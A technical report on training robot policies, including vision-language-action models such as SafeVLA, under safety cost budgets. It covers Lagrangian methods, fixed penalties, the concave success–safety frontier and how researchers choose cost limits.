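# Task success versus safety violations in robot policies trained under constraints

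## What is a safety-constrained robot policy?

A safety-constrained robot policy is a learned controller trained to maximize a reward for doing the task while keeping a separate cost for breaking safety rules, on average, under a limit that people set beforehand. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning developed the method largely on small simulated robots, and *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to large pretrained models that follow written instructions. The limit may reduce task success. For example, a robot that must not brush against anything fragile could pick up fewer of the things its owner asks for, and experiments are needed to measure how many fewer.

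### Policies, rewards and episodes

A policy is a function that takes what a robot observes and gives each available action a probability. The robot picks its next action at random according to those probabilities. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. Each attempt at a task, called an episode, runs from a starting position until the robot signals that it has finished or reaches a time limit. The robot receives numerical rewards during the episode, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. Most algorithms shrink later rewards by multiplying them by a discount factor, a number slightly below 1, once for every step that has passed.

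The reward can be as simple as 1 for completing the instruction and 0 otherwise, as in *FLaRe* (Hu, Hendrix and colleagues, 2024). Without discounting, the expected return then equals the robot's success rate. With a discount factor of 0.99, completing the task at step 300 adds about 0.05 to the return, so training favours quick successes over slow ones.

Most recent work concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pretrained policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard design in which a visual encoder turns the images into features, a language model combines those features with the instruction, and a decoder produces the motor commands. Some models also receive the robot's joint positions. Because one camera frame rarely shows everything that matters, the policy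 uses past observations as well as the current one.

A VLA trains first on images and text from the internet, then on demonstrations of robots doing tasks. One common collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot. The second stage is behaviour cloning, which raises the probability that the model gives to whatever action the demonstrator took. This objective doesn't account for whether the robot finished the job or knocked over a glass on the way, so any caution in the resulting policy comes from the demonstrations. An explicit reward and cost are added only in a further stage, reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, in which the cloned policy practises, usually in a simulator.

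### Cost and the cost budget

At every step, the simulator returns a cost as well as a reward. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei used the simplest version, which is 1 at any step where the robot does something unsafe, such as touching a vase or entering a hazard zone, and 0 otherwise. They kept cost separate from reward for two reasons. First, a rule such as not striking a human applies whatever the robot is building, so a cost function should transfer between tasks better than a reward function. Second, they argued that a safety requirement usually has a saturation point, past which fewer violations no longer make the system meaningfully safer. This argument is easier to accept for scuffed furniture than for injuries, but it explains why they set a limit on cost instead of minimising it.

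The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action. The constrained kind, which the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in 1999, adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. With a single cost the problem reads:

maximise J_r(π) = E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T ]

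subject to J_c(π) = E[ c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T ] ≤ d

Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and cost at each step, T is the last step, and E is the average over the episodes that π produces. The cost budget is d, which some papers call the cost limit or threshold and write as b. Ray and colleagues describe it as a setting that a human selects. Other authors discount the two sums, and Zhang and colleagues also let the reward depend on the instruction. A policy is feasible if it meets the budget. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues note in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) that the standard treatment assumes at least one feasible policy exists.

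Because the constraint applies to the expected number of violations, it limits the average across episodes but not the total in any single episode. If the budget is 2, a robot that breaks a rule for exactly two steps in every episode meets it. So does a robot that breaks no rules in nine episodes out of ten and scrapes along a wall for twenty steps in the tenth.

Stricter forms of the constraint cap the probability that an episode's total cost passes some level, or cap the average cost over the worst few per cent of episodes. Others require that no step ever break the rule. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of the torque limit on a robot's joints, where a single violation can ruin the hardware. Learning handles this last kind badly, so engineers often add a separate filter that corrects the policy's actions as the robot runs. *VLSA* (2025) proposes such a filter for VLAs, on the grounds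 that constrained training leaves safety dependent on a model's probabilistic outputs. Most training methods still use the expected-cost form, which is what "meeting the budget" usually means.

### Training with a Lagrange multiplier

A training algorithm cannot easily maximise one quantity while holding another under a limit. The usual way round this is to fold the cost into the reward, with an adjustable weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

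L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ · ( J_c(π) − d )

For any given λ, the best policy is the one that earns the most when each unit of cost subtracts λ from the reward. Kushwaha and colleagues read the multiplier as the price of a violation. Training then alternates between the price and the policy:

1. The current policy runs in the simulator, which logs reward and cost at each step.
2. The training program works out the mean cost per episode and subtracts the budget from it.
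3. It multiplies the difference by a small step size α and adds the result to the multiplier, which it never lets fall below zero: λ ← max(0, λ + α · (J_c − d)).
4. It updates the policy to earn more of r − λc, and the cycle starts again.

Zhang and colleagues start the multiplier λ at 0.001 and use a step size of 0.035. Suppose the budget is 5 and a policy incurs a mean cost of 15. One update raises λ by 0.35, so a violating step now reduces the reward by about 0.35 instead of 0.001. If the policy later lowers its cost to 3, each update reduces λ by 0.07, and the task reward regains some of its influence. They run 32 copies of the simulated robot at once and update the policy after every 128 steps of each. They also divide the combined objective by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier does not cause wild jumps in the policy.

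Under suitable mathematical conditions, the cycle settles at a multiplier that gives the best policy within the budget. In practice, the result depends on how the multiplier is tuned. Zhang and colleagues train with the OmniSafe software library. According to its documentation page *Lagrangian Methods*, a high starting value or step size for the multiplier can leave the agent with little reward, while low ones can leave it breaking the constraint. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) reports that too large a step size also makes the multiplier swing up and down without settling. So two runs with the same budget can produce robots that behave rather differently, and a low success rate under a constraint may reflect a badly tuned multiplier as much as a strict limit.

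*ShieldVLA* (2026) notes that this remains the main way to train VLAs under constraints, and proposes an alternative. *SafeDojo* (2026) keeps a CMDP-style objective but uses a video model to predict future costs, so much of the training takes place in generated video.

### The fixed penalty

The older and simpler approach subtracts cost from reward with a constant weight and sets no budget. Hu and colleagues do this in one of their experiments, subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each collision. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that a fixed penalty is the same as a Lagrange multiplier with a step size of zero.

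OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the difference between a fixed penalty and a constraint using the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With a fixed penalty, the designer sets the fine at the start. If trips pay enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. With a constraint, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

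Nobody can tell in advance what collision rate a given penalty will produce. Ray and colleagues observe that an agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may not learn anything if it is too severe. Finding the right value takes repeated training runs. In an example from outside robotics, Ramirez and colleagues needed seven runs to find the penalty that left a neural network with half its connections, whereas a constrained method can reach that target in one.

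Their more fundamental objection is that for some problems no constant weight gives the right answer. Their example is to minimize cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit between 0 and 1. With any weight under 1, the solution is x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. With any weight over 1, the solution is x = 0, where sin x is 0 but cos x is at its maximum. The correct answer lies between these two points.

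It is less clear how far this applies to robots. In a CMDP, expected reward and expected cost are both linear in how often the policy visits each state-action pair, so a correct penalty weight exists, provided the policy can choose randomly among different behaviours. A neural network trained for a finite time only approximates this. I therefore think the practical objection matters more than the fundamental one. The right penalty weight probably exists, or nearly so, but one has to search for it.

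### The basic measures

Success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task, whether or not it breaks a safety rule. Cumulative cost is the total cost over one episode, and papers usually report its mean over many episodes. Violation rate is the share of episodes with at least one broken rule.

The same mean cumulative cost can correspond to very different violation rates. If a robot breaks one rule for one step in each of ten episodes, its mean cumulative cost is 1 and its violation rate is 100%. If it leans on a door for ten steps in one episode and breaks no rules in the other nine, its mean cumulative cost is still 1, but its violation rate is 10%.

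The Pareto frontier is the set of policies for which neither success nor safety can improve without the other getting worse. Suppose one policy succeeds in 80% of episodes at a mean cost of 3 and another in 75% at the same cost. The second is off the frontier because the first succeeds more often. A third policy with 70% success and a mean cost of 1 may well be on the frontier, since neither of the others is as safe.

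### The running example: SafeVLA

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, presented the integrated safety approach (ISA) at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. Later papers mostly refer to it as SafeVLA. It has the parts described above (a pretrained policy, a reward, a cost, a budget and a multiplier), and researchers compare many later methods with it.

The starting point is SPOC, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained entirely by imitation. In roughly 200,000 computer-generated houses, a planner with full knowledge of the house computed the shortest path to an object, and the model learned to copy the planner's moves from camera images alone. One camera faces the direction of travel and the other, at a right angle to it, faces the arm. At each step the model picks one of 20 actions, such as moving the base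 20 cm, turning by 6 or 30 degrees, shifting the arm, picking something up or ending the episode. SPOC has a text encoder for the instruction but no large language model, which makes it an unusual VLA by Li and colleagues' description. Findings on SPOC may therefore not carry over directly to the bigger models.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark of three tasks, called Safety-CHORES, in the same kind of simulated home. In Safety-ObjNav, the robot has to find a named object somewhere in the house. In Safety-PickUp, it starts in front of a surface and has to pick up a particular object. In Safety-Fetch, it has to find an object and then pick it up. An episode that goes past 600 steps counts as a failure. The test uses about 200 houses per task, none of which the robot saw in training.

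The cost comes from five kinds of safety rule, which the simulator checks automatically:

- Corners: the robot collides with something while in a confined space, which the simulator recognises by comparing how many nearby points the robot can and cannot reach.
- Blind spots: the robot hits an object that it saw a moment ago but that is now out of view.
- Fragile collections: the robot disturbs items in a dense cluster of objects, typically while reaching for something else.
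- Critical points: the robot upsets a precariously placed object, such as a knife on the edge of a table. To find these objects the simulator gives each one a tiny push and notes which ones move.
- Dangerous equipment: the robot touches anything on a list of hazardous things, which includes gas, handsaws and, a little surprisingly for a home, grenades.

Each violation adds a cost of 1. Violations involving corners and dangerous equipment add this cost at every step on which they occur, so a robot that keeps driving into the same door frame keeps accumulating cost. The other three rules concern a sequence of events, and breaking one adds the cost once, on the last step of the sequence. Severity doesn't affect the cost, so a bump in a corner counts the same as contact with a lit stove. Zhang and colleagues chose this for clarity and say that real deployments would need weights. Cumulative cost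 in their experiments therefore reflects how often violations occur, not how much harm they do. Their general formula allows a separate budget for each rule, but the update rule in their appendix uses a single multiplier on the total cost, so training can trade one kind of violation against another.

The main comparison is with FLaRe, the method of Hu and colleagues, which fine-tunes the same SPOC model with reinforcement learning for task completion alone, without any safety cost. Hu and colleagues had to use a learning rate about ten times smaller than usual and drop the customary bonus for random exploration. Without either of these changes, success on the fetching task fell to zero. Since FLaRe and SafeVLA share a base model, the gap between them mostly reflects the constraint. Zhang and colleagues set SafeVLA's cost budget as a fraction of FLaRe's final cost.

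A second comparison model, FLaRe-RS (for "reward shaping"), subtracts the safety costs from the reward as a fixed penalty. It uses the same learning rate, batch size and network as SafeVLA, and is the fairer test of whether the budget and the moving multiplier add anything beyond penalizing violations. All of these comparisons take place in simulation. Zhang and colleagues also ran a pick-up policy on a real two-armed robot and documented that trial with videos.

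## Why should a tighter budget cost task success?

In theory, tightening the budget can never raise the best achievable success rate and usually lowers it, because a lower limit rules out some policies and adds no new ones. Some papers report that a constraint made their robots more successful, but this can happen only if one of the assumptions behind this argument fails. How much success a robot loses depends on what it can do instead of breaking the rule, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

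### A robot with three behaviours

Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from a crowded shelf and can only reach straight for it, take a careful detour around the other objects, or stand still.

| Behaviour | Success rate | Mean cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reach | 0.90 | 10 |
| Careful detour | 0.80 | 2 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 |

Without a budget, the robot should always reach directly. With a budget of 4, always reaching directly would exceed the budget, while always taking the detour would use only half of it. The robot can use the rest by choosing between the two at random at the start of each episode. If it reaches directly with probability p, its mean cost is 10p + 2(1 − p), which equals 4 when p is 0.25. Its success rate is then 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.825. Standing still in some episodes would lower this rate. Replacing a detour with standing still loses 0.80 of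 a success and saves 2 units of cost, which is only enough to turn a quarter of another detour into a direct reach and gain 0.025.

With a budget of 1, even the detour exceeds the limit, and the robot can lower the average only by standing still in some episodes. The best mix is half detours and half standing still, which succeeds 40% of the time. Reaching directly in one of every ten episodes would also meet the budget, but would succeed only 9% of the time.

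| Budget | Best mix | Success rate | Success gained per extra unit of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | always direct | 0.90 | 0 |
| 4 | 25% direct, 75% careful | 0.825 | 0.0125 |
| 1 | 50% careful, 50% still | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 25% careful, 75% still | 0.20 | 0.4 |

### Why the ideal frontier is concave

On a graph of success against budget, the best mixes form a line that rises steeply from 0 to 0.80 as the budget goes from 0 to 2, then gently to 0.90 at a budget of 10, and stays flat after that. The curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as the budget loosens, so the first cuts to a loose budget lower success the least. Cutting the budget from 10 to 2 removes 80% of the violations and lowers success by 10 percentage points. Another 80% cut, from 2 to 0.4, lowers success from 0.80 to 0.16.

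Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the frontier has this shape for constrained reinforcement learning in general, not only for the invented numbers. If a policy mixes the best policies for two different budgets, its mean cost and mean reward are averages of theirs, weighted by the proportions of the mix. The best policy for the budget in between must do at least as well as the mix, so the frontier never dips below a straight line joining two of its points. For example, if the robot could also make a timid reach with a success rate of 0.30 and a cost of 1, it should never use it, because taking the detour half the time and standing still the other half gives a success rate of 0.40 at the same cost.

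The robot can make its random choices during the episode instead of picking a policy at random at the start. Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs contains the standard results for problems with finitely many states and actions, and *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Zadorojniy and Shwartz, 2005) restates them. A mix of deterministic policies (ones that always take the same action in the same state) can match the averages of any policy, and so can a single policy that randomizes along the way. With K constraints, some optimal policy needs at most K such random choices. A robot with one budget can therefore act predictably everywhere except in a single state, such as the place where the detour splits from the direct route. With a separate budget for each of the five kinds of safety rule in Safety-CHORES, it might need up to five random choices.

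Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, find that when costs are averaged over time, the resulting frontier consists of flat pieces joined at corners. Each corner is a deterministic policy, and neighbouring corners differ in the policy's action in exactly one state. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) finds the same geometry when later rewards are discounted. A robot that sees through cameras has a vast number of states, so its ideal frontier would have enough corners to look like a smooth curve.

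### The multiplier as the slope

The slope of the frontier is the success that one extra unit of budget adds. It is 0.80 / 2 = 0.4 below a budget of 2, and (0.90 − 0.80) / (10 − 2) = 0.0125 between 2 and 10. These are also the values of the Lagrange multiplier at which training should settle. With a multiplier of λ, the three behaviours score as follows:

- Direct reach: 0.90 − 10λ
- Careful detour: 0.80 − 2λ
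- Standing still: 0

The best mix for a budget of 4 uses both the direct reach and the detour. A policy that maximises the score will use both only if they tie, which happens at λ = 0.0125, where each scores 0.775. Adding back λ times the budget, 0.0125 × 4 = 0.05, gives 0.825, the success rate of the best mix. For a budget of 1, the detour has to tie with standing still, so λ is 0.4.

The match between the two calculations is the "zero duality gap" in the title of the paper by Paternain and colleagues. They prove that it holds whenever the rewards are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly under the budget (Slater's condition). In the example, standing still satisfies this condition for any budget above zero. Their proof considers all possible policies, and they show that the gap remains almost zero when the policy is a sufficiently flexible neural network.

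Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the slope to measure how restrictive a budget is. Cutting the robot's budget from 4 to 3 lowers its success by 0.0125, but cutting it from 2 to 1 lowers it by 0.40, 32 times as much, so the size of the budget alone doesn't show how restrictive it is. The multiplier also depends on the units of the reward. If a success earned 10 points instead of 1, both multipliers would be ten times larger and the robot would behave the same way, so raw multipliers from different experiments are a poor guide to which constraint was harsher.

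### Budgets that change nothing

The robot that always reaches directly has a mean cost of 10, so any budget of 10 or more leaves its best policy unchanged. The multiplier stays at zero and the constraint is inactive. Zadorojniy and Shwartz state the general rule that if the optimal policy meets a constraint with room to spare, it remains optimal without that constraint.

If a paper sets a budget of 12 for this robot and reports no loss of success, it has shown only that the budget was loose. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by basing SafeVLA's budget on FLaRe's final cost.

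### When giving up is the best policy

When the budget d is below 2, the best policy abandons a fraction 1 − d/2 of its episodes, which is half of them at d = 1 and three quarters at d = 0.5. This policy is not over-conservative, because no other policy meets the budget and succeeds more often, although people watching the robot would probably conclude that something had gone wrong in training.

In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) call a policy safe Pareto optimal if it meets the safety limits and no other policy that meets them does at least as well on every objective and better on one. Because the comparison leaves out unsafe policies, the robot that stands still half the time is safe Pareto optimal with a budget of 1, even though reaching directly would more than double its success. The definition differs slightly from the Pareto frontier as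 this report uses the term, because it treats cost only as a limit and not as something to improve. If the budget were 12, a policy with 0.90 success and a cost of 11 would be safe Pareto optimal in this example, although the direct reach has the same success at a cost of 10.

When some requests cost more than others, a robot can do better than giving up at random. Suppose that half the shelves are clear and half are cluttered, and that the detour succeeds 80% of the time on both but costs 0.5 on a clear shelf and 3.5 on a cluttered one. The average cost is still 2. With a budget of 1 and no direct reach available, the best policy attempts every clear shelf and about 43% of the cluttered ones. Its success rate is 0.57, compared with 0.40 for giving up at random, but all of the abandoned requests involve cluttered shelves. So a budget on average cost can lead a robot to neglect one kind of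 request without being told to.

The loss also depends on what the robot has learned to do. Suppose it also has a slower reach that succeeds 70% of the time at a cost of 0.5. With a budget of 1, the best policy uses the slow reach two thirds of the time and the detour one third of the time. It succeeds about 73% of the time, and the robot never has to stand still. A steep drop in success under a tight budget may therefore mean that the task is dangerous or that the robot has few safe skills.

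### Why fixed penalties reach only the corners

With a fixed penalty, the scores above make the best behaviour always the direct reach if the penalty weight is below 0.0125, always the detour between 0.0125 and 0.4, and always standing still above 0.4. These are the three corners of the frontier. No weight picks out the mix of 25% direct reaches and 75% detours that a budget of 4 calls for.

The correct weight for this budget is 0.0125, but at that weight every mix of direct reaches and detours scores 0.775, from direct reaches alone, with a cost of 10, to detours alone, with a cost of 2. Training with this weight therefore doesn't favor the right mix over any other.

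This makes penalties awkward to tune. Raising the weight from 0.02 to 0.3 would change nothing, but raising it from 0.39 to 0.41 would make the robot stop working. *SafeDojo* gives this kind of sensitivity as a reason for using an explicit constraint with VLAs. Luo and Pappas give an example from outside robotics, in which a sensor decides when to transmit over an unreliable link. The same transmission policy is best for every weight between 108.7 and 178.1, so trying many weights in that range only produces the same policy again.

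In some problems, even the corners are of little use. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible at a base between them, where it can't stay for two steps in a row. The best policy is to toss a fair coin at every step. Suppose instead that the agent is trained on a reward of 1 for each step at the base and a fixed weight for each step in a region. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can and neglects at least one region. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent moves into that region and never leaves. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same reward.

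A moving multiplier does not entirely escape this problem. Take the step size of 0.035 that Zhang and colleagues use, set the budget to 4, and suppose that the robot fully relearns its best behaviour after every update:

1. At λ = 0, the robot reaches directly and its cost is 10. This is 6 over the budget, so λ rises to 0.21.
2. The detour is now the best behaviour. Its cost is 2 under the budget, so λ falls by 0.07 at each update.
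3. After three updates λ is back at 0, and the cycle repeats.

The robot reaches directly in one round out of four, which is the ideal mix. But this mix exists only across all of training, so a researcher who stops at any one round gets a robot with a cost of either 10 or 2. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observed this kind of switching in their experiments. They solve it by giving the policy the multiplier as an extra input and continuing to update the multiplier after training, so that the robot changes its behaviour as violations accumulate.

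This problem is probably milder for a large neural network, because it changes gradually between updates. Varied tasks also have many corners close together, so the nearest one may be close enough to the budget.

### Where the ideal picture can fail

The calculations so far assume that the budget applies to the average over episodes. Suppose instead that no single episode may exceed the limit, and that each behaviour always incurs exactly its listed cost. With a limit of 4, the robot could only take detours, and its success rate would be 0.80. With a limit of 1, it could only stand still, and its success rate would be 0, compared with 0.40 under the average budget. Success would then change in steps instead of along a concave curve. Tightening the limit from 9 to 3 would not affect the success rate, but tightening it from 2 to 1.9 would reduce it from 0.80 to 0.

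The same staircase appears if the budget applies to the average but the robot is not allowed to randomise. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, argues that randomness is hard to justify in engineering applications such as autonomous driving because it raises questions of accountability and explainability. After an accident, for example, a manufacturer might have to explain why its robot takes the risky route in a random quarter of its attempts. Ruling out randomness also makes the problem harder to solve. Deciding whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, whereas the same question for randomised policies reduces to a set of linear equations and inequalities.

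Experiments contradict the last assumption, that training finds the optimum, most clearly. On one navigation task, Spoor and colleagues trained policies with a fixed weight chosen for a cost limit of 25, and the policies' mean cost was 4.75. The gap could reflect a corner of the kind described above or the smoothing they applied when estimating the right weight. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports a worse failure on a simulated racing track, where a standard Lagrangian method was trained with budgets of 15, 25 and 35 and violated the tighter budgets by more. Each budget had a single training run of a million steps, so this is weak evidence about the method in general, but it shows that a measured curve can look very different from the ideal one.

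## How do researchers choose the cost budget?

Researchers most often set the cost budget by copying a number from an earlier benchmark or by taking a fraction of the cost that an unconstrained robot incurs. Some limit a learned estimate of the cost, some cap the probability of any violation, and some set the budget to zero. The choice determines how far a policy has to move along the tradeoff between task success and safety, so a constrained policy's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing where the budget came from.

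### The limit of 25

A cost budget of 25 per episode dates from the Safety Gym experiments that Ray and colleagues published in 2019. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, still used it for three families of simulated robots. In one of these, a robot heads for a goal or a button among hazards, and each episode lasts 1,000 steps. With a cost of 1 per violating step, a budget of 25 lets the robot break a rule on 2.5% of steps. It could use up the budget in one slow drive across a hazard zone or in 25 separate one-step touches.

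Hazra and colleagues also applied the limit of 25 to robots that run under a speed limit, in tasks with varying episode lengths, and to ball- and car-shaped robots that circle or gather objects near a boundary. They don't explain in their main text why the same number suits all of these tasks. The convention lets researchers compare algorithms directly, but it isn't tied to how much harm 25 violating steps would do.

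A policy trained with a cost limit of 25 doesn't necessarily keep to it, so a reader needs the measured cost as well as the budget. The training method of Hazra and colleagues gives the policy a small bonus for staying under the limit, and a setting called α determines how large the bonus can get. On two running tasks, the policy stayed within the limit when α was 0.5. When α was 0.1, it earned more reward but often exceeded the limit. They still chose 0.1 for the tasks with goals and buttons, where the policy often went over the limit and collected much more reward.

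Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) set higher budgets for harder tasks in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*. The budget is 5 for three running robots, 20 for reaching a goal, 35 for pushing an object and 40 for pressing buttons. This makes it more likely that some useful policy can meet the budget on a hard task, but it bases the limit on what a robot can manage. The budget allows twice as many collisions for pressing buttons as for reaching a goal, though a collision does no less damage in the first task than in the second.

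### A share of an unconstrained policy's cost

Zhang and colleagues set SafeVLA's budget at 20% of the cost at which FLaRe, the version trained only for task success, settled. They describe this as a common practice that avoids arbitrary absolute values. On the navigation task, FLaRe's cost settled at 11.5982, which gives a budget of about 2.3 violations per episode.

They also tried 10% and 50%, or budgets of about 1.2 and 5.8. Stricter budgets led to lower measured costs, so the constraint was working. They report that the 10% budget "might slightly impact" success, and chose 20% as a balance. A small loss at 10% would fit a pattern where success barely changes at loose budgets and falls faster at tight ones, but three settings are too few to locate where the decline steepens, and the sweep stopped before success fell sharply. The sweep also covered only navigation, so it doesn't show what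 a 10% budget would do to fetching, where robots succeed less often and break more rules.

The 20% figure is arbitrary, and Zhang and colleagues chose it partly by looking at the success rates it produced. That is a reasonable way to tune an algorithm but an odd way to set a safety requirement, because the success rate helps determine the limit that is supposed to constrain it.

The paper doesn't state whether each task had its own budget, but the results make sense only if it did. SafeVLA's mean cost on fetching was 8.08, which is more than three times the navigation budget of 2.3 but just under 20% of FLaRe's fetching cost. (Another table in the paper gives 8.98 for the same policy and task, which would be slightly over 20%. One of the two figures is probably a typo.) The table below applies the 20% rule to the costs in the final tests, which differ a little from those at the end of training.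 Its last column applies the rule to SPOC, the imitation-trained model from which both FLaRe and SafeVLA started.

| Task | FLaRe's cost | 20% of FLaRe's cost | SafeVLA's cost | 20% of SPOC's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 12.36 | 2.47 | 1.85 | 2.70 |
| Pick-up | 7.08 | 1.42 | 0.37 | 2.06 |
| Fetching | 43.36 | 8.67 | 8.08 | 2.79 |

One weakness of the rule is that a less safe reference policy produces a looser budget, as the fetching row shows. Training SPOC for success alone raised its success on fetching from 14% to 60.5%, but it also tripled the cost, from 13.97 to 43.36, and so tripled the budget. If Zhang and colleagues had taken 20% of SPOC's original cost instead, the budget would have been 2.79, and SafeVLA's cost would have been nearly three times that.

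A budget of 8.67 is also loose in absolute terms, since it would allow about 87 violations a day in a home where the robot fetches ten things daily. Many of these could be repeated contacts with the same door frame, because a corner collision adds to the cost at every step, but they could equally include knocking over fragile things.

If the reference policy already behaves well, the 20% rule can set a stricter budget than necessary. For example, if a robot averaged one violation every ten episodes without any constraint, the rule would set the budget at one every fifty, whether or not the remaining violations mattered. The rule fixes only a relative improvement, and only people who know the setting can decide whether the result is safe enough.

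### One budget for every rule

The 20% limit applies to the total over all five kinds of safety rule, and most of that total comes from minor collisions. In the navigation results, corners and blind spots account for 11.5 of FLaRe's 12.0 violations per episode. Contact with dangerous equipment accounts for 0.02, or about four contacts in the 200 test episodes.

Under the constraint, corner violations fell from 7.79 to 0.54 per episode, but contacts with dangerous equipment rose from 0.02 to 0.065, or about 13 in 200 episodes. Zhang and colleagues say violations fell in every category, which is true compared with SPOC (0.218) but not with FLaRe (0.02). The counts are small and the rise may be due to chance, but a budget on total violations would not prevent it. A separate budget for dangerous equipment, set at 20% of FLaRe's rate, would have been 0.004 per episode, or one contact in 250 episodes.

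Separate budgets would let researchers set a strict limit on violations involving stoves and a looser one on those involving door frames. Separate budgets would also require more data, because a training program can't reliably estimate a rate of one in 250 from a few dozen episodes. Researchers could instead weight each violation by its severity.

### Discounted limits and undiscounted results

SafeVLA defines its constraint as a limit on a discounted sum of costs, with a discount factor of 0.99, but its result tables give the plain total over the episode. These can differ a great deal because an episode can last 600 steps. A violation at step 300 adds only 0.049 to the discounted sum, compared with 1 for a violation at the start. Under a discounted budget of 2.32, a robot could break a rule on 63 consecutive steps from step 300 and still comply.

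Training probably used the undiscounted total cost, because Zhang and colleagues take the budget from FLaRe's cumulative cost and their training curves compare SafeVLA's average cumulative cost with the limit. If so, the budget of 2.32 and the measured cost of 1.85 are in the same units. If the limit were discounted, the tables couldn't show whether the policy met its budget.

The difference matters most for robots that search a large house. Most of a long episode comes after the first hundred steps, and a discounted limit gives little weight to anything the robot hits that late.

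### Rare bad episodes under an average limit

Even an undiscounted limit on average cost permits a robot to behave badly in one episode out of ten if it behaves well in the rest. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, make such cases visible by reporting the share of violation-free episodes next to the mean cost. With a standard Lagrangian method, a simulated car that had to drive in circles broke no rules in 86% of episodes, yet its mean cost was 22. The other 14% of episodes must therefore have averaged a cost of about 157. The same method on a hopping robot with a speed limit gave a mean cost of only 2.9, but 42% of episodes contained a violation, and those episodes averaged about 7 violating steps. Both mean costs are below the customary limit of 25. The figures are averages over five training runs that differed widely, so part of the car's cost may come from one bad policy rather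 than occasional violations by a good one.

In the cost distribution that Zhang and colleagues plot, no SafeVLA episode had a cost above 10. The budget didn't require this, and another run that met the same budget could have had a few episodes with much higher costs. Zhang and colleagues mention limiting the cost of the worst few per cent of episodes as a possible next step.

### A budget on a learned estimate

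SafeVLA's simulator records exactly when the robot touches something. *SafeDojo* trains its policy in video generated by a model, which provides no such record, so it sets the budget on an estimate. A small neural network called the safety head takes the video model's internal state and the robot's next eight actions, and predicts the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The cost of an attempt is the mean of its 16 highest probabilities, and the budget for the average cost over a group of 16 attempts is 0.2.

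A budget of 0.2 is hard to translate into collisions. If the safety head were always certain and correct, an attempt with three steps of contact would cost 3/16, or about 0.19, which is just within the budget, and one with four would cost 0.25. Any attempt with at least 16 steps of contact would cost exactly 1, so pushing against an obstacle for 100 steps would cost no more than pushing for 16.

The final policy's estimated cost was 0.101, about half the budget. The *SafeDojo* paper cautions that this doesn't establish that the policy would meet the real constraint in deployment, and its test results support this caution. The researchers examined this on a task in which the robot moves a bowl to a plate past an obstacle. The robot hit the obstacle in 28% of test episodes and spent an average of 8.7 steps per episode in contact with it, or about 31 steps per episode with a collision. If all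 of the episodes with a collision included at least 16 steps of contact, the cost, measured exactly, would have been 0.28, which is over the budget.

The safety head separates risky steps from safe ones well. On this group of tasks, it scored 97% on a measure of how often it gives a step with contact a higher probability than a step without contact. But a budget depends on the absolute size of the predictions. If the safety head halved every probability, its ranking would stay the same and the budget would become twice as loose.

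The budget may also have had little effect on training. Each update changes the Lagrange multiplier by 0.05 times the gap between the estimated cost and the budget, so with a budget of 0.2 and a cost of 0.101, the multiplier falls by only 0.005. Training lasts for 20 to 100 updates, so the multiplier's starting value has a lot of influence. With the same budget, the policy completed the task without a collision in 38% of episodes when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6.

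### A budget inferred from people's judgements

Li and colleagues learn the budget along with the cost. People compare pairs of recorded episodes and say which one is safer, and they also mark each episode as safe or unsafe. A neural network learns a cost that agrees with these labels, shifted so that zero separates safe episodes from unsafe ones. Researchers don't have to choose a number because the budget is implicit in the labels.

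Training limits the average cost, but the labels mainly show how costs rank. Real costs tend to have a long tail, since a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit another. The usual model of pairwise preferences produces a more symmetrical distribution and underestimates the average. On a navigation task with a true limit of 20, a robot trained with this model had a real cost of 27. An earlier method that learns from shorter segments stayed well under the limit, with a cost of 8, but earned about a quarter of the reward. Li and colleagues push the estimated cost of unsafe episodes further above the safety threshold, and their robot's cost was 18.5.

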